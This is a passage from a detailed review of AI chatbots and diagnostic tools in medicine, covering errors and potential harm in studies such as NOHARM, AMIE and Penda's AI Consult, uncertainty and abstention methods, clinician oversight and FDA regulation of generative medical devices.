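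In about half of the failed conversations, the mistake appeared to come from the user. One participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

Other mistakes came from the model. Two participants worked from the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. The other called it "terrible" but didn't mention the sudden start, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room.

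The two messages differed in more than wording, because only the first user described the headache as sudden and extremely severe. Such a headache can mean bleeding around the brain, so a difference between the replies was reasonable. The advice to rest was still wrong. The second message described a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also mean meningitis and was enough to justify urgent care.

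The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that chatbot replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. A user can therefore choose the wrong condition even when the chatbot names the right one.

The participants were describing someone else's invented illness, which may have made them less careful or detailed than they would be about their own. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the trial. That should help when users leave out facts, but not when they ignore a correct answer. The trial would have to be repeated with current models to show how much of the gap remains.

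### Finding the cause of a wrong decision

A developer can often separate these causes by changing one step and running the case again. The table applies this to the invented patient.

| What went wrong | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient left out a fact | She never mentioned the tablet | Add the tablet to her message and compare the answers |
| The model missed a fact it had | The tablet was in her record, among years of old results | Shorten or reorder the record without removing relevant facts |
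| The reader missed a correct answer | The program listed the tablet third, and she read only the first suggestion | Compare the program's reply with what she decided |

The first and third failures can happen even if the model has seen many similar cases. Retraining it on more rashes and sodium results would do little to prevent either, but a question about medicines or a clearer reply might help.

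Only the second could be a failure caused by an unseen input, and the check doesn't prove that it is. A model may do badly on a long record because the arrangement is new to it, or because it handles all long records badly. Neither Hager and colleagues nor Bean and colleagues could compare inputs that had appeared in training with inputs that had not.

Responsibility can also be shared. If a chatbot could have asked the patient about her medicines but didn't, its developer can't reasonably blame her for the whole error.

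### How often could the advice cause severe harm?

NOHARM, a test built from doctors' requests for specialist advice, rates the possible consequences of a model's errors, whereas accuracy counts a missed cold and a missed heart attack equally. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues released it in *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and later expanded it to cover 2026 models.

The test has 100 cases based on written consultations at Stanford, with ten variants of each. The researchers changed details to protect patients' identities and sometimes added missing information, so the cases are somewhat tidier than the originals. Across the cases, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9.

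Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out a needed one is an error of omission. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that carrying it out could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed. No patient received the advice, so the result measures the harm that could occur if a doctor followed it exactly and did nothing else.

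In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

Dangerous recommendations like Gemini's were a minority of the severe errors made by 20 language models and four clinical search tools, and more than 80% were omissions. The share of cases with a potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the systems and was lowest for the clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering.

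Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system reduced this potential harm by about a third, and the best reduced it by more than 90%. A doctor deciding whether to use such a system also has to compare it with the realistic alternative, which may be a specialist appointment months away.

The omission figure probably includes some actions that a competent doctor would take without a reminder. The marking software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. But omissions are also hard for a reader to notice, because a reply that recommends three sensible tests and leaves out the urgent one contains nothing that looks wrong.

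Other tests also find more harm from omissions than from dangerous advice. In *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission, and Claude Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16. A study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), simply counted unsafe answers to 222 patient questions and found rates of 5% to 13% for four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

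Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. They used conventional resources for two cases, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and chose any resource they liked for two. Access to AI improved their scores modestly, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

The physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. So medical training doesn't remove the problem seen in the Oxford trial, where people failed to benefit from correct advice. Some physicians may have had good reasons to reject a suggestion, but they received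 no credit for being cautious about an action the experts had approved.

### The beginning of a case

The Mass General Brigham study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 cases, each revealed in stages. Medical students marked the answers at each stage against a standard medical manual. Fierce Healthcare reports that every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but, more than 80% of the time, failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis.

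By the final stage, the test results may have ruled out nearly everything else, whereas a patient's first message usually leaves several possibilities open.

The researchers had switched off web search and extended reasoning, so the 80% figure may not apply to these products as people normally use them. Strict marking could also produce a high failure rate, because a list that contains the right disease may still fail for leaving out other conditions a doctor should consider.

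### Google's system in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google tested its conversational system, AMIE, with patients who had real symptoms. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose older records Hager and colleagues had used. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for it.

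One hundred patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript before the visit. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

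Two patients did not complete their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). The final diagnosis was in the top three for 73 (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

Doctors who rated the diagnosis lists without knowing their source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the patients' own doctors, but they rated the human doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The human doctors had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's record and, in many cases, the transcript of AMIE's conversation with the patient.

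No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it depended on a doctor's judgement. Some of those doctors had read AMIE's suggestions first, which may partly explain why their diagnoses agreed with AMIE's. This influence is unlikely to explain the whole result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high among the 46 patients with confirming tests.

A physician watched each of the 100 chats live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm. None needed stopping, but by the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The supervisors spoke to three patients, once to check for an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

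The study also excluded many difficult inputs. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health problems, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a computer. Even after this screening, two more patients had to leave during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded on their booking form. One had a pregnancy-related problem and the other had a mental health problem.

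Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made patients less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Patients using an unsupervised product would send more such messages, so the study supports a larger supervised trial more than it supports public release.

### A warning system for clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies in ordinary care. It tested AI Consult, a tool for clinicians, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The study, done in partnership with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others worked without it.

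AI Consult sends the visit notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the history or diagnosis. It shows green if it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a possible safety problem. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing but still makes the decision.

Independent physicians reviewed notes from the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. One visit in about 18 avoided a diagnostic error, which is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. The rate without the tool must therefore have been roughly

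$$\frac{5.5}{0.16} \approx 34\%$$

and the rate with it about 29%. A useful tool still left diagnostic errors in more than a quarter of the visits reviewed.

The reviewers saw only the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult warned about missing details, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that patients in the AI group recovered more often.

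Penda had to control when the model received its input as well as what the input contained. In early testing, dismissing a red alert started a new check while the clinician was still writing the next section, so the model checked an unfinished note and produced repeated, inappropriate alerts. Engineers fixed this by changing the trigger. The team had also included Kenyan guidelines and examples of each alert level in the model's instructions, so another clinic can't assume that GPT-4o alone would produce the same results.

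### Harm outside studies

Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. This is reassuring evidence from ordinary care, but such reports depend on someone connecting a bad outcome with the tool. Dangerous advice is more likely to be reported than a missing warning, because a clinician may never learn that the tool should have given one.

Calculating the rate of harm from public chatbots would require counting both the people who followed their medical advice and the people harmed by it. The studies here provide neither count. NOHARM measures potential harm in selected cases, and the Oxford participants had no real illness that bad advice could worsen. A lawsuit can document one person's conversation in detail, but its claims are allegations until a court has tested them, and even a proven case doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

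It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. If the invented patient stayed at home after a reassuring reply and had a seizure, investigators would need her exact messages, the version of the model and some idea of whether she would otherwise have seen a doctor. They could rerun the messages with the missing details added, but if the company had since replaced the model, they might learn little about the reply she received.

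## Can a system recognise inputs it cannot handle, and what limits the harm?

It is difficult to work out afterwards why a chatbot gave harmful advice, so ideally the program would detect a problem input before answering. It could then abstain by declining to answer, asking for more information or passing the case to a person. It can't abstain on every unseen input, because nearly every message is unseen and most are harmless. It needs a score that rises when its answer is likely to be wrong.

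### Distance from familiar cases

A model represents each message internally as a long list of numbers, and messages with similar content usually get similar numbers. A developer can run its development cases through the model, store the resulting lists, and measure how far a new message lies from them. Some of the numbers vary a lot between ordinary cases and others hardly vary, so the software divides each difference by its usual spread. In a simplified form, the distance is

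$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

where $z_i$ is one of the new message's numbers, $\mu_i$ is the average of that number among the development cases, and $\sigma_i$ is its usual spread. If the average is 2 and the spread is 0.5, a message with a value of 4 is 4 units away. With a spread of 2, it would be only 1 unit away. The developer then picks a cutoff, such as the distance that only 5% of familiar cases exceed.

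This check works best for inputs that differ obviously from the development data, such as a message in another language. It is weaker when a small change matters. For example, changing "after my trip" to "before my trip" may barely move the numbers, although it would make a reaction between the tablet and the sun much more plausible. The check also can't detect that a familiar finding has taken on a new meaning, as sudden loss of smell did in 2020. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model can compare messages only with its own data, so it may flag material that appeared thousands of times in the foundation model's training data.

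The check also raises false alarms. Suppose the program would get 20 of every 1,000 messages wrong, and the check flags 16 of those 20 along with 5% of the other 980. It then flags 65 messages, only about a quarter of which the program would get wrong, and misses 4 errors.

Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether its answer is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that such a probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Probes are therefore likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

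### Disagreement between repeated answers

The same researchers tested semantic entropy, which needs no examples of right and wrong answers. The program answers a question several times with some randomness. Software then groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy in bits is

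$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a program answers the invented patient's message ten times. Six answers blame the new tablet, in wordings such as "low sodium from a diuretic" and "diuretic-induced hyponatraemia" (the medical term for low sodium). Three blame an infection from her trip, and one blames underactive adrenal glands. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

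If all ten answers gave the tablet as the cause, the entropy would be 0, even if each was worded differently. A measure that compared exact wording would then give 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, including life-science questions. Its average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for the best alternative. The models they tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

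The result depends on how the software groups the answers. "Low sodium caused by a diuretic" implies "low sodium", but not the reverse, so the software would put them in separate groups and overstate the disagreement.

Lists of diagnoses are harder to compare. The system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from every run, groups them by meaning, and sends the case for review if the entropy is above a threshold. But if every run returned the same five diagnoses, they would spread evenly over five groups, and the entropy would be high even though the runs agreed completely. Comparing only the leading diagnosis from each run would avoid this.

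### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, so it misses an error that the program repeats. If the invented patient had an infection that first appeared after the model's training ended, every run might wrongly name the tablet as the cause. The entropy would then be 0, and the answer would pass the check.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this weakness on general science and trivia questions. They collected 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that stayed the same from those that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 on varying errors but 0.46 on consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 on questions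 about common misconceptions, which models can learn from the text people write. Probes scored 0.77 to 0.92 on those questions.

The same problem occurs with medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) had small open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

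Reasoning at length may make a model's errors harder to find by looking for disagreement between its answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. It also made the models wrong less often, so patients might still be better off, but none of the tests was about diagnosis.

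A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Wang and colleagues instead built a system that searched for evidence against the unanimous answer, then had the model answer eight more times with that evidence included. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, and right answers 3% to 6%. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers did not change.

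### Stated confidence

A program can also state how confident it is in an answer. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the program is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Testers sort the answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

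Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 95%, but 85% of them are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 70%, and 70% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) evaluates two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, some of which have no correct option and others of which are impossible to answer. Earlier work with this benchmark concluded that language models lacked the awareness of their own limits needed for reliable medical reasoning.

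| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUC for separating right from wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognised that the correct option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised an unanswerable question | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure. The other model is small and cheap, so the gap doesn't show how fast leading models have improved. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high.

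A program can also have a small overall calibration error while being badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it always states 90% confidence, and is right on 90% of 980 familiar messages but only 30% of 20 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 88.8%, so its calibration error is only 0.012, although its confidence on the unfamiliar messages is 60 percentage points too high.

There is some evidence that this happens in medicine. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty estimates varied with clinical specialty and question type. Maximin Lange, a researcher quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), describes models that gave the same confidence score to a textbook case and to a patient from a context absent from their training. The article gives no figures for this observation.

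### A set of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions. With 99 patients whose diagnoses are known, one version works like this:

1. For each patient, the software subtracts the probability that the model gave the right diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right diagnosis unlikely.
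2. The software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, the software returns every diagnosis whose score is 0.85 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns a probability of 55% to the invented patient's tablet, 25% to an infection, 12% to a drug allergy and 8% to an adrenal problem, the set contains the tablet and the infection. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, so the developer can send patients with large sets to a doctor.

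The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score with the 99 others. If all 100 patients come from the same mix, her score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, the set includes her diagnosis. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which returns larger sets.

The guarantee fails if the new patient comes from a different population than the 99 calibration patients. If they were described in hospital notes and she types at home, her score may not be equally likely to take each position when ranked with theirs. The model might give her real diagnosis a probability of 2%, which would leave it out of the set. A disease missing from the model's list can never be in the set. The developer could restore the guarantee by calibrating on patients like her, but it has no such patients when the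 input is unfamiliar.

Even when the mix is right, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Sets that include the right diagnosis for 93% of 950 ordinary patients and 40% of 50 unusual ones still reach 90% overall. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a free-text diagnosis doesn't have.

Wang and colleagues used a related method to limit the error rate among the answers their system gives. With the limit at 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. But the error rate across all the unanimous questions was only 13.4%, already within the limit. The system apparently withheld many answers because it had too few calibration cases to show that giving them would keep the error rate within the limit. With more cases from the same source, it could answer about nine in ten of the unanimous questions.

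### Do models decline when they should?

A model may answer even when it has an explicit option to abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 990 exam questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On average, the models chose a wrong option for about 70% of the altered questions. Adding an instruction that encouraged abstention reduced this to 48%.

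On the altered MedQA questions, that instruction lowered GPT-5.4's rate of wrong choices from 64% to 42% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 81% to 65%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. The other four models lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on those questions. The instruction therefore has little downside for most models and is worth using, although much of the problem remains.

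The researchers also tested 861 natural health questions. When a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, the models gave overly specific guidance in 73% to 96% of cases. When it lacked details but sounded urgent, they did so in only 5% to 36%. The models' caution seemed to depend more on alarming content than on missing facts. This could harm someone like the invented patient if she forgets her blood result, because three days of fatigue and a new tablet sound mild. Language models graded these answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

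Machcha and colleagues removed key details from exam questions and had reviewers judge whether abstaining was right. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where the reviewers thought it should. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden.

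Models can also become less reliable at abstaining as the input becomes less familiar. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models said when they were unsure. The small model Phi-4-mini scored 91 out of 100 in languages such as Russian and Bengali, but 25 in languages such as Hausa and Somali, which have much less text for training. The larger DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 91 to 84.

### Asking for the missing detail

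Follow-up questions help when missing details make an input unlike those seen in development. According to *MedClarify* (2026), missing details raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and questions chosen to reduce uncertainty improved accuracy.

A program can choose such a question by calculating how much the answer should lower the entropy. Suppose the tablet and an infection are equally likely causes of the invented patient's illness, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that 80% of patients with the infection have a fever, compared with 10% of those with a reaction to the tablet. The probability of infection then rises to 89% if the patient reports a fever and falls to 18% if not, so asking about fever lowers the uncertainty to about 0.6 bits on average. Asking again about fatigue would help little, because both causes produce it. The calculation only considers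 diagnoses already on the program's list, so it won't lead to a question about a disease the program has left out.

Newer models differ widely in when they ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 simulated patients, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's details. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more detail or pass the case to a clinician. Their choices differed in 137 of the 200 situations. When given every detail, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of them.

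The researchers then compared giving Qwen the details it requested with giving it details picked at random. It gave a diagnosis 68% of the time with the requested details and 57% with the random ones, and 65% and 67% of those diagnoses, respectively, were right. The requested details may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate, but the sample was too small to be sure of either effect.

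When Qwen was allowed to request more information, it avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones, compared with a version that could only answer or abstain. Some of the lost diagnoses became referrals, so a clinic would have to decide whether avoiding the errors was worth the extra referrals. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) proposes scoring how much of the relevant information a model obtains separately from its diagnosis, because a model can reason well and still fail to request information.

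### Turning the message into fields

Before diagnosing, a program could convert the invented patient's message into fields, such as "New medicine: diuretic" and "Rash: yes", and ask her to confirm them. This mainly helps with new wording, because "water tablet" and "water pill" would both be recorded as "diuretic". She could also correct the program if it had instead recorded a tablet for purifying water.

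Converting a patient's free text into fixed fields loses anything that has no field. If there is no field for travel, the program drops her mention of a trip, and the diagnostic step can't connect the trip with an infection. She may not notice, because checking the entries on a screen is easier than spotting a missing one. The program could show her any words it had not matched to a field and pass them on to a doctor.

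There is little evidence to support the confirmation step. In Google's Boston study, patients could correct the program's summary, but a supervising doctor still had to fix the error about a past operation. The extraction step can also introduce mistakes. Yang and Wu mention earlier research in which software extracting data from clinical text left uncertain items blank, which would at least show the user what to fill in.

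A developer could then pair the language model with a structured diagnostic program that uses the confirmed fields. This may help with new combinations of familiar findings, because the two programs can fail on different patients, as DXplain and GPT-4 did. Disagreement between them could trigger a review. However, the doctor would have more suggestions to read, an extraction error could still make the structured program's suggestions wrong, and the pairing would not help with a disease that neither program covers.

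### Narrowing what the program accepts

Danielle Bitterman, a cancer doctor at Harvard Medical School, spoke to the FDA's advisory committee in November 2024. Her presentation, *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), listed limits on input types, languages and tasks among other controls. These limits address new combinations of data types and some new content. Ordinary code can reliably enforce a limit on file types, but a limit on topics is less dependable because software must first interpret the free text.

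A text-only version of the program would miss the invented patient's rash. Limiting the program to well-tested languages would be reasonable given Phi-4-mini's scores, but it would exclude everyone who writes in another language.

Rejecting an input can also be unsafe, since giving no advice could have caused severe harm in many of the NOHARM cases. A program that can't accept a message should still direct the patient to someone who can help.

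### Looking up trusted sources

The most direct way to handle new content, such as a recently approved drug, is retrieval, in which a program searches approved documents and bases its answer on them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that such a program can more safely refuse to answer when it finds no evidence.

The invented patient's "water tablet" doesn't name the drug, though, so the search might not find the right document. Even the right document can't establish that the drug caused her illness. The clinical search tools did best in NOHARM, but they differed from the other systems in more than retrieval, so the test can't show how much retrieval contributed.

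A system's rule for when to search also matters. The system that Wang and colleagues extended searches for documents only if its first eight answers disagree, so it gave its 100 unanimous wrong answers on MedQA without consulting any source.

### Clinician review

A doctor can in principle catch errors on any kind of unseen input, even when no automatic check flags a problem. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee considered a trained person in the loop essential. Bitterman warned in slides that developers "cannot rely only on human oversight", because people tend to accept automatic recommendations even when they would have decided differently alone.

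In a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors had been trained in AI and were free to ignore the model. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. Those using GPT-5.4 left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could lead them to follow fewer wrong suggestions but also to leave out more good ones.

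Doctors' review is also likely to be weakest on the errors that automatic checks miss. The errors that a disagreement check misses are the consistent ones, which may look more convincing. Suppose a program is wrong about 100 patients, and a disagreement check flags 60 of the errors, all of which doctors correct. If doctors also caught half of the other 40, 20 errors would reach patients. If they caught only a quarter, 30 would.

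Doctors could write down their own diagnosis before seeing the program's, which would make it harder to defer to the program but take more time. The FDA's committee also discussed monitoring how often clinicians correct a program's errors. A fall in that rate could mean that the program has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. A hospital could find out which by occasionally giving clinicians practice cases that the program is known to get wrong.

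## How do regulators handle a device whose inputs cannot be listed?

Automatic checks and reviewing doctors both miss errors, so someone has to decide whether a program is safe enough to sell with the errors that remain. In the United States, the FDA decides this for medical devices. It first establishes what a device is for, then asks for evidence that the device does this safely, and both steps are harder when the possible inputs cannot be listed.

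### What the maker intends and what the program does

The FDA defines intended use as a product's general purpose, which depends on the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent can include what they say about the product and how they designed and distribute it, so a "not for diagnosis" label doesn't determine the intended use on its own.

Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. A program that only helps a clinic with its paperwork is not a device. Other programs may count as devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against them because the risk is low. A program that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment advice specific to them is a device, and the FDA focuses its oversight on such products.

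In 2016 Congress also excluded from the FDA's device rules some software that supports decisions by health professionals. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and the software must not analyse medical images. If a doctor types in the invented patient's sodium result, her new tablet and her trip, a program that lists possible causes with its reasons might qualify for the exclusion. If the doctor adds the photo of the rash, or the patient uses the program herself, the exclusion probably no longer applies. The maker of a form can control what users enter by choosing the fields, but with an open box, whether the exclusion applies can depend on what each user puts in.

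The FDA's 2024 background paper uses an app that checks for interactions between herbs and drugs to illustrate the problem. The user enters one herb and one drug, and the app reports whether the medical literature describes an interaction and of what type. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against such an app. A generative version with the same stated purpose but without sufficient controls might find an interaction and then direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug. That would be a treatment recommendation, a new device function that its maker never declared. The app could also invent an interaction. It might still not be a device, but it would give false information to patients who wanted known facts.

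A generative product may also be unable to use 510(k), a shorter route to market for devices with low to moderate risk that need FDA review before sale. To use this route, a maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA considers a generative device likely to raise different questions of safety from a non-generative one, even if both have the same intended use. Its maker might then need the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, or the more demanding premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices.

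Instructing a language model not to act as a medical device may not be enough to prevent it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device and instructed them to comply. The models still gave device-like advice, particularly in emergencies. Urgent advice does not meet these criteria because a clinician has no time to check the reasoning behind it.

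Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The result also shows a conflict between regulation and safety. Someone who describes a heart attack needs to hear that it is an emergency, and a program designed to withhold that warning to preserve its legal status would be more dangerous. A maker therefore can't treat every departure from the intended use as a fault to remove.

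### The advice from 2024

In its background paper, the FDA calls it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" that a generative model might encounter, and adds that undisclosed details of other companies' foundation models make this even less feasible. The agency's answer was to complement review before release with monitoring afterwards.

In November 2024 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed what the review should contain. According to the FDA's summary, the members suggested testing edge cases, meaning unusual inputs near the limits of what a device should handle, to learn how often it fails and in what ways. They also wanted makers to report:

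- whether the device gives the same answer when somebody repeats a test
- estimates of its uncertainty, and its rates of error and hallucination (false content that the model makes up)
- how severe its errors are
- results from stress tests
- performance in different populations and settings

The advice on edge cases is sensible, but the maker still has to think of the cases, which is the hardest step. A maker might test an 85-year-old with an extremely low sodium and never consider a photo that contradicts the message. The members also wanted makers to tell users which information a device had used for its decision. That would help with the invented patient's photo, although a model's own explanation is weak evidence that it used the photo.

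The committee saw safety as a responsibility shared by manufacturers, health systems and the professionals who use the devices. Under existing FDA guidance, a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into a device gives up control over changes to that software but remains responsible for the device's safety. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device, one whose model continues to learn in use.

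### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper mentioned earlier, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA says it doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

The paper rates the risk of each device function on two scales. According to the law firm Covington (2026), one is how strongly the software directs the user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although the program only provides information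 in both cases. A program that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would be rated less risky than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating of an output that directs someone to act. Functions for patients may be rated higher, because patients often can't check the output. Sending people to hospital unnecessarily also counts as a harm, so a manufacturer can't make a device look safe by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

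With open inputs, one conversation can cross several levels of risk. The invented patient might first ask whether a water tablet can cause a rash and later ask whether to stop taking it. Stopping could improve her sodium level, but it could be dangerous if she takes the tablet for heart failure. The FDA's paper addresses this by assessing conversations along realistic paths instead of one message at a time, though somebody still has to decide which paths are realistic.

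For evidence before a device's release, the FDA suggests a "competency-based approach", which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the way doctors are evaluated. The agency reasons that examiners don't test a doctor on every situation the doctor might meet, and can't test a device with open-ended inputs on every situation either. The assessment has two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, likens these to verification and validation, which check that a device meets its specification and then that it meets its users' needs.

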